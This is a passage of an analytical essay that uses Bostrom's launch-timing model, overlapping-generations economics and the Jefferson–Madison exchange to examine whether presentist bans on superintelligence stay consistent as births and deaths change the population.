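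This reading suits populations that look after their own interests, but it doesn't help someone who holds presentism as a moral view. An official might believe throughout her career that only the living count. On that view, she ought to press in 2030 for a treaty that sets the launch for 2060, and in 2060 she ought to press for its repeal, though she has learned nothing new and her moral view is the same. She can't explain the switch by saying that she belongs to a different group, since presentism required her at both dates to count all the living and give her own interests no special weight. She has followed one theory throughout, and its requirements conflict. That may or may not be a fault in the theory, but it already gives her a practical problem in 2030. If she can't bind her successors, presentists won't carry out a plan to launch in 2060, and she must choose among the plans they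 will carry out.

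## A model in which every generation agrees

In that example, the founders and the people of 2060 ranked the same two launches differently because everyone dies at exactly 80. Bostrom makes a different assumption about death in his model of when to launch, and successive generations choose the same date no matter how many of the people counted have since been replaced.

### What a launch date is worth

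The timing model keeps the death rates from the now-or-never choice, m₀ = 1/40 a year before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. It adds a launch risk that falls as safety research goes on. If the risk is p₀ today and safety progress is r, the risk of a launch after t years is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt).

A fall of 10% a year, for instance, means r = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The years of life that a person alive today can expect, if the launch comes after t years, are

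E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the expected number of years lived before the launch. In the rest, e^(−m₀t) is the chance of still being alive at the launch, 1 − p(t) is the chance that it succeeds, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years that follow a success. At t = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p₀) × 1,400, the value of launching now. As t grows without limit, it approaches 40 years, the value of a permanent ban.

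To find the best date, suppose the launch risk has reached p and someone proposes waiting another year. The living gain a year of ordinary life before the gamble. They also gain from the fall in risk, which at a yearly rate of rp is worth rp/m₁ years. On the other side, each of them has a chance m₀ of dying during the wait and so losing the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have offered. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

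1 + rp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

At a risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, the left side is about 75 years and the right side 17.5, so the living should wait. At a risk of 10% the left side is about 16 years and the right side 31.5, so they should already have launched. The two sides are equal at the acceptable risk:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom solves the same condition for the length of the wait, which is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*), or zero if the risk is already below p*. Because the risk only falls, it passes p* once, so there is a single best date.

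The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast research progresses. With no progress it is 97%, the same as in the now-or-never choice. It falls to 69% with progress of 1% a year, 18.6% with 10%, and only 3.4% with 50%, because a short wait then improves safety greatly. It also depends on what the living have to gain. If medicine cut the death rate to 1/1,400 without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would be zero, at least in this version of the model, which counts years of life but not their quality.

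Most of the resulting waits are short. Bostrom notes that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. The longest wait in his basic table is 58 years, for a launch risk of 99% that falls by only 0.1% a year. (A commenter who recoded the model found a misprint in the table. The wait for a risk of 95% that falls 1% a year should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.) So in this model a ban lasts for generations only if catastrophe is almost certain at the start and research reduces the risk very slowly. But adding a yearly discount of 3% on future years of life stretches the 58-year wait to 825 years.

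The formula for p* contains two death rates and the rate of safety progress, but not the date of the review or the number, ages or birth dates of the people whose interests count.

### The same question in year three

Suppose the launch risk is 50% now and falls 10% a year. The acceptable risk is then

(0.0250 − 0.0007) / (0.0250 + 0.1054) ≈ 18.6%,

and the risk takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years to fall that far. A presentist therefore wants a ban of 9.4 years.

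Three years later, governments review the ban. About 7% of the people alive at the start have died, and the presentist now counts newborn children in their place. Research has gone as expected, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 36.5%. The acceptable risk is still 18.6%, so the remaining wait is ln(0.365/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 6.4 years. This gives the same launch date the founders chose, 9.4 years after the start of the ban.

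The two generations also agree about the other dates. The table gives the expected years of life per person, calculated from Bostrom's formula, for five launch dates.

| Launch in year | Launch risk | Expected years, judged in year 0 | Expected years, judged in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 700 | No longer possible |
| 3 | 36.5% | 828 | 890 |
| 9.4 | 18.6% | 910 | 977 |
| 20 | 6.1% | 813 | 873 |
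| 30 | 2.1% | 668 | 717 |

All the figures in the last column are higher, because anyone alive in year 3 has already survived three years of waiting, but the order is the same. This is no accident of the numbers. Someone alive in year 0 can expect about 2.9 years of life before year 3, whichever later date governments choose, and has a 92.8% chance of getting that far. For any launch from year 3 onwards, then,

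value in year 0 ≈ 2.9 + 0.928 × value in year 3.

Multiplying every plan's value by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each cannot change how the plans rank. This argument is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula and holds for any pair of review dates. The model therefore has no time inconsistency, as defined here.

If governments miss the date, the launch risk in year 12 would be 14%, already below the acceptable level. A presentist would then want an immediate launch rather than a new waiting period.

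The population changes little in nine years, but successive verdicts also agree on the 58-year ban. By the time it ends, only 23% of the people alive at the start are still alive. By year 30, the risk would have fallen from 99% to 96.1%, still above the acceptable level of 93.4%, so a review then would keep the ban for another 28 years. More than half of the people counted in that review would have been born since the ban began, and they would choose the same end date as the founders.

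Bostrom asks readers of the forum version not to fixate on the numbers. The generations' agreement doesn't depend on them, because changing p₀, r or the two death rates would move the date equally for everyone.

### Would the wait start afresh every year?

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper asks whether the models have an "infinite regress issue". The commenter imagines three dates a year apart, at each of which the living have an average of 40 years left. Suppose the best delay calculated at the first date is three years. The commenter thinks the answer will be three years again at the second date and every later one, because the model counts only the interests of the living, and so the launch would never come.

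The commenter is right that life expectancy is the same at each review, but the wait also depends on the current launch risk, which falls between reviews. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the model recommends a three-year wait only if the risk is 25.6%. A year later the risk is 23.0% and the recommended wait is two years. After another year the risk is 20.7% and the wait is one year. In the third year the risk reaches 18.6% and the launch goes ahead. The model would recommend three years at every review only if someone kept entering the original 25.6%.

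That could be a mistake, if reviewers reused the founders' estimate as though it were current. It could also be accurate, if research achieved nothing during the first year and the risk is still 25.6%, while everyone still expects it to fall by 10% in the year ahead. The launch would then slip by a year, but a delay caused by unforeseen bad news is not a time inconsistency.

People who learn from such disappointments could not keep postponing the launch forever. After several years without progress, they should expect less progress in future and so accept a higher risk. Once they expect the risk to fall by less than about 6.8% a year, a risk of 25.6% is acceptable and a presentist would launch at once. The idea that failures in safety research should bring the launch forward is uncomfortable. But if waiting hardly reduces the risk, then for people who count only the living, it brings little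 benefit to offset the deaths that occur in the meantime.

A ban might also make the launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause and lead to a sudden, riskier advance when it ends. The estimated risk might then stay level or rise despite good safety work. If the founders foresee this, they can include it in their forecast and choose a date accordingly. Otherwise, later generations will have learned something the founders didn't know when they chose the date.

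The commenter's worry does come true in a more elaborate version of the model, though not because of births. In that version, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, that people discount the future at 3% a year, and that life after a successful launch is twice as good. For a risk of 50% that falls 0.1% a year, his table gives a wait of 1.9 years. After that wait the risk is still 49.9%, so running the model again would give almost the same answer and delay the launch by nearly two more years, and then again. The paper doesn't include these repeat runs. At that rate of progress, the risk would take more than 900 years to reach 20%, and even at 20% the table gives a wait of three days.

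This happens because the formula counts each person's years from the date of the review and gives the first few a very high value. People want to secure those years before they gamble. By the next review they have lived them, and the next few years now have the same high value. A single person who was never replaced would keep postponing in the same way, much as Strotz's planners depart from their plans when a date draws near. With faster progress the effect is slight. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, this version gives a wait of 8.4 years, and rerunning it in year 3 puts the launch at about year 8.7. The basic model avoids this problem because it gives every year of life the same value.

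### A newborn in place of a 90-year-old

Generations agree in the basic model because the death rate is constant. If one person in 40 dies each year regardless of age, a newborn and a 90-year-old have the same prospects. Each can expect 40 more years and has a 37% chance of living at least that long. When the 90-year-old dies and a child is born, the presentist counts a different person, but the total of expected years for each launch date doesn't change. If births outnumber deaths, the total grows in the same proportion for every date, so the ranking of dates stays the same.

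The constant death rate makes the generations' verdicts agree, just as a constant discount rate keeps one person's plans consistent over time in Strotz's account. A year's delay reduces the chance of living to see the launch by about 2.5%, whether that year is the next one or the fiftieth from now.

A constant death rate changes the outcome of the earlier example, which compared a launch in 2060 at 70% risk with one in 2110 at 5% risk. If the rate is one in 40, the people of 2060 can expect 420 years each from an immediate launch and 410 from a launch in 2110. The founders, looking ahead from 2030, can expect 219 years from the earlier launch and 215 from the later one. The margins are narrow, but both generations now prefer 2060. If the risk in 2060 were a little higher, both would prefer 2110.

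The death rate doesn't have to stay constant. Bostrom considers cases in which it doubles, or drops to the level of a healthy 20-year-old, once superintelligence becomes technically possible. He also considers cases in which safety research goes very fast for the first few weeks or months that scientists have the finished system to study, then slows down. Changes like these can shift the best date by years. But if everyone foresees them and they affect everyone alive equally, the founders and their successors will still rank the remaining dates in the same order, by the same argument as for years 0 and 3.

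A constant discount rate makes no difference to the agreement either. If people discount future years of life at a rate ρ, the acceptable risk becomes

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

At 3% a year, this lowers it from 18.6% to 15.1% in the worked case and lengthens the ban from 9.4 to 11.3 years. This formula doesn't depend on the date of the review either, so a review in year 3 would leave 8.3 years of the ban remaining.

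The agreement does require that the young and the old face the same risk of dying at any given time. Bostrom adopts this as a simplification, and for a choice made once, by the people alive today, it may distort the average only a little. It matters more when the people counted change, because death rates rise with age. A child who takes the place of a 90-year-old is far less likely to die while waiting for a safer launch.

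## How new births postpone the launch date

When death rates rise with age, successive generations can choose different launch dates. The cause is population renewal, the replacement of those who die by people born after the first verdict. The people alive when a ban begins die at a rising rate as they age, while births keep the population as a whole young. A year of waiting that looked like a large loss in the first plan can look like a small one when it arrives, because many of the people then alive have most of their lives ahead of them.

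An invented example shows how far new births can postpone the launch. It uses the population from the earlier example of a reversed verdict, spread evenly over all ages, with everyone dying at exactly 80 unless a launch comes first. The average person has 40 years left, as in Bostrom's model, but only one in 80 people dies in the first year of waiting, compared with one in 40 in his model.

### Eighty years each

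Of the people alive at the start, (80 − T)/80 remain after T years. One eightieth of the original number die each year, so the annual death rate among those who remain is 1/(80 − T). It rises from 1.25% at the start to 1.8% after 25 years and 5% after 60.

If the launch comes after T years, at a launch risk of p(T), the expected years per person are

E(T) = [T²/2 + (80 − T) × (T + (1 − p(T)) × 1,400)] / 80.

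The term T²/2 covers those who die before the launch, who live T/2 years on average. Everyone else lives T years and then faces the gamble. Differentiating shows that further waiting is worthwhile as long as

(80 − T) × (1 + rp × 1,400) > (1 − p) × 1,400,

where r is the rate of safety progress. As before, the left side is the gain from another year's wait and the right side is the loss from deaths during it. The two sides are equal at the acceptable risk:

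p* = [1 − (80 − T)/1,400] / [1 + r(80 − T)].

This is Bostrom's formula with 1/(80 − T) in place of his constant death rate of 1/40. As T grows, the remaining people die at a higher rate, so they should accept a higher risk rather than wait.

Suppose the launch risk is 80% and falls 1% a year. The acceptable risk for an immediate launch is 52%, so a presentist waits. By year 25 the launch risk has fallen to 62%, and the acceptable risk for those still alive from the start has risen to 62%. The first plan is therefore a ban of about 25 years. (With the constant death rate, the ban would last 14 years.)

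When the planned launch date arrives, a presentist counts everyone alive at that time, including the children and young adults born during the ban. The table shows what happens if people review the ban each time a planned date arrives.

| Review in year | Launch risk at the review | Share of the living born under the ban | New launch date | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | Year 25.3 | 62.0% |
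| 25.3 | 62.0% | 32% | Year 35.7 | 55.9% |
| 35.7 | 55.9% | 45% | Year 39.8 | 53.6% |
| 39.8 | 53.6% | 50% | Year 41.4 | 52.8% |

Each extension is about 40% as long as the one before, and the launch date settles near year 42, at a risk of 52%. With a review every three years, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the launch would also come in year 42.

The launch date moves later because births keep the population's death rate from rising. In year 25, the surviving members of the original population die at 1.8% a year, but the whole population, including those born since, dies at 1.25%, the same rate as when the ban began. The highest risk it would accept for an immediate launch is therefore 52% again, and the actual risk of 62% is too high.

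In year 25, the survivors of the original population can expect 532 years from an immediate launch and 510 from a launch in year 36, so they still prefer the original date. People born under the ban can expect 532 years from an immediate launch and 628 from the later one, since all of them will live to see it. The average over everyone alive is 532 years for launching and 547 for waiting, so the presentist waits. But in year 0 the presentist preferred a launch in year 25, with 385 expected years against 370 for year 36. This time inconsistency makes the ban longer than planned.

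Fast safety progress nearly eliminates the postponement. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the first plan is to launch after 13.6 years at a risk of 12%, and the date eventually settles at 15.3 years, when the risk is 10%. Births lower the acceptable risk here too, but research makes up the difference in less than two years. When the risk falls only 1% a year, reducing it from 62% to 52% takes 17 years. The postponement would probably be smaller in a real population, where deaths are spread over more ages than in this example.

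### Two other reasons to keep postponing

Bostrom warns that a pause might be extended repeatedly without ever being declared permanent. In footnote 20 of his paper, he suggests two ways this could happen. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future. He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation. People who felt this way about superintelligence would think "not today" whenever the launch fell due.

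Hyperbolic discounting can cause delay even without new births, but it plays no part in the 80-year example. Nobody there discounts the future, and the people who approved the first date still want it when it comes.

The footnote's other suggestion is closer to population renewal. The people who influence the launch date may always belong to a group that is neither very old nor very sick and that would benefit from waiting decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new cohort with its own reasons for delay has taken over. No individual is inconsistent here either. But Bostrom's cohorts postpone the launch because they look after their own interests and ignore the people whom waiting would harm most. The reviewers in the 80-year example postpone it even though they are impartial among the living and give the 79-year-olds' interests full weight.

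Self-interested cohorts can also cause much longer delays. Suppose the decision belongs to a council whose members always have a death rate of 0.5% a year and consider only their own prospects. If the risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year, they would accept a risk of 28% and launch in about year 103. If their death rate were below one in 1,400 a year, the rate after a successful launch, they would never launch. Impartial presentists stop postponing around year 42, because one in 80 of the people they count dies each year.

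Bostrom thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An enforced worldwide ban would need such a body.

### Planners who treat the living and the unborn differently

Economists met a similar problem when they asked how a government should divide consumption among overlapping generations. In *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, Calvo and Obstfeld (1988) pointed out that some ways of adding up people's welfare make the best plan time inconsistent, for the reasons Strotz had given. For one particular utilitarian sum, they could split the government's problem into two steps, first choosing total consumption at each date and then dividing it among the people alive.

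*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) studies a government that runs into the inconsistency. People in the model die at a constant rate and discount their own future at a rate δ. The government also cares about people not yet born, and discounts each new generation's lifetime welfare from its date of birth back to today at a lower rate, ρ. It discounts the remaining welfare of people already alive at their own rate, δ. The way it discounts a person's welfare therefore changes when she is born.

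Suppose δ is 3%, ρ is 1%, and mortality is ignored. A woman is 20 in year 0, and a man will be born in year 20. In year 0 the government gives her welfare in year 40 a weight of e^(−0.03 × 40) ≈ 0.30 and his a weight of e^(−0.01 × 20) × e^(−0.03 × 20) ≈ 0.45, so it plans to favour him. In year 20, when both are alive, it gives each person's welfare in year 40 a weight of e^(−0.03 × 20) ≈ 0.55. It now wants to treat them equally, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

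The conflict would disappear if people and the government used the same discount rate. It would also disappear under a weighting that Ekeland and Lazrak attribute to Calvo and Obstfeld, which discounts every life from its date of birth, including the lives of people already born. With the same figures, the weights are 0.20 for the woman and 0.45 for the man in year 0, and 0.25 and 0.55 in year 20. Her welfare counts for 45% of his in both years, so the government has no reason to abandon the plan. But this weighting requires the government to always give less weight to the older of two living people, and Ekeland and Lazrak describe the assumptions it needs as unnatural.

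In Ekeland and Lazrak's model, the government discounts total consumption at a rate that starts at δ and gradually falls towards ρ. It therefore behaves much like a hyperbolic discounter, although no individual in the economy is one. The part of its objective that concerns only the living has a constant discount rate, δ plus the death rate. A government that used only that part would be consistent, which agrees with the earlier result that presentists facing a constant death rate never move the launch date. Ekeland and Lazrak's government is inconsistent because it counts the unborn on different terms from the living. This is a separate source of inconsistency from the one in the 80-year example, where the presentist doesn't count the unborn at all and changes the date because the living grow older.

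Calvo and Obstfeld's remedy is to give each person the same relative weight before and after birth. Under a ban, the first presentist would then have to count people who will be born during it, and so give up presentism. The remedy is also harder to apply to a ban because births in Calvo and Obstfeld's models occur whatever the government does, whereas a failed launch in year 25 would prevent all later births. Anyone who uses the remedy must first decide whether never being born is a loss to a possible person.

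Ekeland and Lazrak also ask what governments will do if each knows that its successors will reconsider. They look for policies that every government would follow if it expected the others to follow them, and find a range of them, because a government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Expectations matter in the 80-year example too. If people in year 25 could choose any later date, they would wait about ten years. But if they believed that the next chance to launch would come in year 50, they would launch at once, because that would give them 532 expected years each, compared with 519 if they waited.

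### How the interests of old and young differ

Averaging over the living hides how widely their preferred launch dates differ. In the 80-year example, everyone knows when she will die, so a 75-year-old would like the launch in just under five years and a 20-year-old in just under sixty. Real people don't know when they will die, but their chances of dying differ greatly. If the launch risk falls 10% a year, Bostrom's formula applied to individuals implies that someone with a 10% annual chance of dying should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone with a 1% chance should wait until the risk is about 8%.

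Bostrom argues that the sick, the poor and the miserable, like the old, should tend to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger. But Europe would lose a larger share of its people than Africa during a year's delay, because so many Europeans are old. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates from the French institute for demographic studies, gives a yearly death rate of 0.75% in Africa and 1.14% in Europe.

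In response to doubts that the very old want centuries more life, Bostrom cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over said how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People also care about their families. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may accept an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

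A presentist might also give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom expects this to favour an earlier launch, though he notes that the effect depends on what makes someone badly off. The old get more weight if being badly off means having few years left. Age matters less if it means having a short life in total, since a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 are then equally unfortunate.

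Extra weight for people with few years left can reverse the direction of the inconsistency, a possibility the paper does not discuss. Take the 80-year population again and divide each person's expected years by ten plus the number of years she would have left without a launch. Someone on the point of death then counts nine times as much as a newborn. If the risk starts at 85% and falls 1% a year, the first plan is to launch after 13.5 years. But by year 6, a reviewer who recalculates the weights would launch immediately. People who had about six years left at the start had moderate weight in the first plan. Six years later they are about to die and have the greatest weight, which more than offsets the effect of births. This weighting is arbitrary, but it shows that a presentist's later verdicts can shorten a ban as well as lengthen it.

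### When the population grows older

Births have kept today's world younger than the population in the example. According to INED, there are 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. In a world of 8.3 billion, that is about 133 million births and 64 million deaths a year. If these rates continued for ten years, roughly one person in seven would have been born since the start. The death rate of 0.77% is less than a third of the rate in Bostrom's model. His rate fits the average number of years people have left but overstates how many will die soon.

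The world population will not stay this young. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects that the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 10.5% in 2025 to 19.6% in 2060. The United Nations projections in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) show the total population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In a population that has long stayed the same size, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so if people live 80 years on average, 1.25% of them die each year.

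An older population has less time to wait. Suppose the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by a relative 1% a year. If the death rate stayed at 0.77%, successive presentists would keep postponing until the risk reached 39%, in about year 71. At an older population's death rate of 1.25%, they would launch in year 42, so ageing can bring the launch forward by decades.

In that comparison, the population ages because fewer children are born. Populations also age because people live longer, which has the opposite effect. If everyone in the example lived to 100, only one in 100 would die each year, the acceptable risk would fall to 46%, and the launch would come in year 54. Narrow medical AI could lengthen lives, so a ban that allowed it could last longer as a result.

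Ageing alone also does not move the launch earlier than the date in the first plan, at least when all years and all the living count equally. The people still alive from the start of the ban still favour that date, and anyone born since is younger and can wait longer. If births in the 80-year example fell by half when the ban began, the review in year 25 would postpone the launch by five years instead of ten, and with no births at all it would keep the original date.

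Countries will age at different rates. United Nations projections reported by Inter Press Service put the median age in China at 50 or more by 2050, while the U.S. Census Bureau expects the United States to age more slowly than other countries. If each government considered only its own citizens, China might be ready to launch first, and the United States might then veto the launch under MIRI's draft treaty.

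### What old and young people say

American opinion does not match these calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was known to be safe and controllable. This group was relatively old, with 45% aged 55 or over. Another 16% wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and 39% of them were under 35.

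Support for milder restrictions follows a similar pattern. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 74% of those aged 65 and over supported a formal safety review before the release of advanced models, compared with 44% of those under 35. In the same survey, as reported in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters overall preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise in any age group.

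These answers don't refute the claim that the old have more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences need not match their interests. Old and young may disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or how good life would be after it, and they may care about their families or future generations. Some may misjudge what is good for them. The model also depends on rejuvenation, which respondents may not expect or want. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 67% said the same of solving major scientific problems.

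If people grow more cautious as they age, an older electorate might keep a ban for longer than is best on a presentist calculation. But today's older Americans may be cautious because of when they grew up, in which case later generations may not be as cautious when they reach the same age. Surveys taken in a single year cannot distinguish these explanations.

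## Permanent bans and the power to bind later generations

If later presentists are likely to move the launch date, the people who adopt a ban have a reason to take the decision away from them. The most thorough way to do that is to make the ban permanent. To a presentist this can seem to do no harm, since nothing that happens after everyone now alive has died affects anyone who counts now.

### What permanence costs its authors

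If two plans are identical until the last person alive today dies, everyone who counts today has the same life under both. A presentist must therefore be indifferent between them, even if one leads to a successful launch and the other to ten thousand years of avoidable illness. With real lifespans, this applies to plans that differ only after about 120 years. In the earlier examples, which assume 80-year lifespans, it applies to plans that differ only from year 80.

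A trivial advantage to the living is then enough to decide between a permanent ban and a repealable one, unless a presentist also counts living people's hopes for their descendants. Suppose everyone correctly foresees a launch risk of 99% until year 80 and 5% afterwards. The first population rejects an immediate launch, which would give each person 14 expected years instead of 40, and must choose between a ban that later people can repeal and one that they can't. Suppose also that people obey the permanent ban better, because nobody hoards chips in the hope that it will end, and that the lower danger of an illegal launch adds 0.1 year, or about five weeks, to each present person's life expectancy. The first population can then expect 40.1 years with the permanent ban and 40.0 with the repealable one, so a presentist chooses the permanent ban. In year 80, each of the eight billion people then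 alive loses about 1,290 expected years because of that choice.

By year 10, an eighth of the living are children born under the ban. All of them will reach year 80, when they will have an average of five years left. A launch then would raise that to 1,330 expected years, a gain of 1,325 each. A permanent ban would forgo this gain, which averages about 166 years per person across everyone alive in year 10, enough to make the five weeks irrelevant.

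The verdict reverses much sooner. This population has 100 million births a year, so about 600,000 babies are born in roughly the first two days. Together they stand to gain some 800 million expected years of life from a launch in year 80, as much as better compliance gives all eight billion people combined. An official who counts only the living should therefore sign the permanent ban but regret it within about three days.

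The verdict changes this abruptly because the launch becomes safe in the same year the last founders die. If the risk fell only in year 100, a permanent ban would remain appealing for twenty years, until the birth of the first people who could live to see it fall. In the original case, a presentist who counted babies already in the womb would reject a permanent ban from the start. If people died at Bostrom's constant rate of one in 40 a year, about 13.5% of the first population would still be alive in year 80. The founders would then lose about 175 years of life each, on average, under a permanent ban, and they would accept one in exchange for an extra five weeks of life only if the safe date were nearly 380 years away.

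Even a repealable ban might never end. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A company that pauses while ahead of its competitors carries less of this risk, because its pause ends when one of them catches up. Under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, no competitor can catch up.

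### Expecting to be overruled

In the example where the risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year, new births delay the launch from year 25 to year 42, which leaves the first population worse off. Economists call planners naive if they wrongly expect their successors to keep to the plan, and sophisticated if they foresee that their successors will change it. A sophisticated population may or may not be able to prevent those changes.

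| First population | Choice in year 0 | Expected years it counts on | Expected years it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly expects successors to keep its plan | Ban, with a launch planned for year 25 | 385 | 346 |
| Foresees the changes but cannot prevent them | Ban, expecting a launch in year 42 | 346 | 346 |
| Can bind its successors | Ban, with a launch fixed for year 25 | 385 | 385 |

If the first population can't bind later ones, the only launch it controls is an immediate one, worth 280 years per person. The ban is worth 346 years per person even with the slip, so the population adopts it. If the population expected the launch to slip beyond about year 54, the ban would be worth less than 280 years per person, and the population would launch at once. It would also launch at once if it feared a permanent ban, which is worth only 40 years per person. Presentists who don't trust their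 successors could therefore choose an 80% risk of killing everyone over a ban they would have preferred if its end date were reliable.

The power to bind is worth 39 years to each member of the first population. They would accept a risk of 66%, rather than the expected 62%, to secure a launch in year 25. People also pay for commitment in ordinary life. Schelling (1980) describes Christmas savings accounts, which lock up weekly deposits until November and sometimes pay less interest than regular savings. Savers accept these terms because the account keeps them from spending the money early. The epigraph of Strotz's paper is the passage in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up so that he can't move.

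With the ban, much of the loss from commitment falls on people born later. In year 25, about 5.5 billion of the original population are alive, along with 2.5 billion people born since. Launching then, as planned, rather than in year 42 gives the older group about 310 billion more expected years and the younger group about 390 billion fewer.

The founders could get the launch date they want without fixing it, by controlling only the procedure for extending the ban. People alive in year 25 would prefer to wait about ten more years. But if the treaty allowed extensions only in blocks of 22 years or more, they would find an immediate launch slightly better than an extension, and would launch on time. This fails if the founders' successors can shorten the blocks.

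Founders can also influence later choices through what they leave behind. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) study governments of overlapping generations that cannot dictate their successors' choices. In one of their examples, each government cares mainly that people who are young now will have enough to consume in old age, and it thinks later governments invest too much and transfer too little to the old. They interpret redistribution between generations as a second-best commitment that offsets these choices. Safety research would be a more attractive tool for a ban's founders, since the launch date hardly slips when research is fast.

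### One launch ends the matter

A ban survives only if every generation keeps it, because a single generation can end it for good by launching superintelligence. If each generation has a 10% chance of launching, the ban has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five generations and a 35% chance of surviving ten. People who want a ban to last for centuries therefore need much more than a secure majority in their own time.

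The calculation treats each generation's chance as independent. If instead there is a 10% chance that the first generation's values turn against the ban, and otherwise no generation ever launches, the ban has a 90% chance of surviving five generations. The true figure is probably between these two results, because children inherit many but not all of their parents' attitudes and institutions.

Within one generation, the law may favour keeping the ban. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could block the other countries from lawfully ending it. But a veto does not enforce the ban, so inspectors, judges and soldiers in each new generation would still have to stop people from building superintelligence.

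An unrepealable ban, like a launch of superintelligence, would be irreversible. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of launching and a 5% chance of making the ban unrepealable, and otherwise leaves the decision to the next. Eventually one of the two happens, and a launch is twice as likely as a permanent ban. A generation that renews an ordinary ban leaves both possibilities open. Anyone who thinks later people should have a say therefore has a reason to prefer renewal, but a strict presentist has no such reason until those people exist.

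### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought the living had no right to decide so much for later generations. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, written in France that September, he asked whether one generation may bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it produces without using it up.

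Jefferson reasoned that when a man dies, his land reverts to society, and his heirs or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. He has no natural right to leave the land burdened with his debts. If he did, he could use up the produce of several future generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson applied the same reasoning to all the members of a society together, and held that no higher authority exists to make one generation pay the debts of the one before it.

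Jefferson worked out how long a generation may bind itself by first imagining that all its members turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real populations lose and gain members every day, so he proposed a constant term, which runs until a majority of the adults alive at the start have died.

Jefferson calculated the term from the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. A society with that many births each year, whose members died at the ages in the table, would have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt for longer than that, and that every law and constitution expired after the same period. Enforcing one for longer was, he wrote,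 "an act of force and not of right".

In the 80-year population, half the adults alive when the ban began would be dead after 29.5 years. A ban meant to last until year 80 would therefore need renewal around years 30 and 59. Each time, the living would have good reason to renew it if a launch still carried a 99% risk.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people are already free if they can repeal a law. He thought the power of repeal was a poor substitute for an expiry date, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt legislatures, and every proposal has to pass several checks. A majority that opposes an old law may therefore fail to remove it. This argument is especially strong for a worldwide ban whose repeal needs the agreement of rival powers.

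Jefferson held on to the idea for the rest of his life. In 1816, according to the Wilson Quarterly, he wanted Virginia's constitution to provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years, and in 1824, at 81, he again denied that one generation could bind all later ones.

Jefferson's principle and presentism have different implications for a ban, although they sound alike. Jefferson forbids the living to burden their successors, who will have the same rights over the earth when their turn comes. A presentist in year 0 gives those successors no weight and so has no reason to let the ban expire for their sake. The two views differ even more over a launch. A presentist can recommend a launch with a 62% chance of killing everyone, even though it puts at risk the property that, on Jefferson's principle, the living are supposed to hand on.

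### Madison's reply

James Madison answered Jefferson in February 1790 that the idea was great but did not altogether fit human affairs. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he considered constitutions, laws that the legislature cannot revoke, and ordinary laws separately. He feared that a constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would encourage factions. If people failed to agree in time, they might have no government for a while.

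Madison's main objection of principle concerned commitments that a legislature cannot revoke. He argued that nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for the improvements they inherit from the dead. A nation may also borrow for the benefit of people not yet born, as when it repels a conquest whose evils would last for generations. Madison thought that the debt of the United States had perhaps been incurred chiefly for posterity. Paying it off might take longer than 19 years. He therefore proposed that later generations should owe no more than the value of what earlier ones had done for them.

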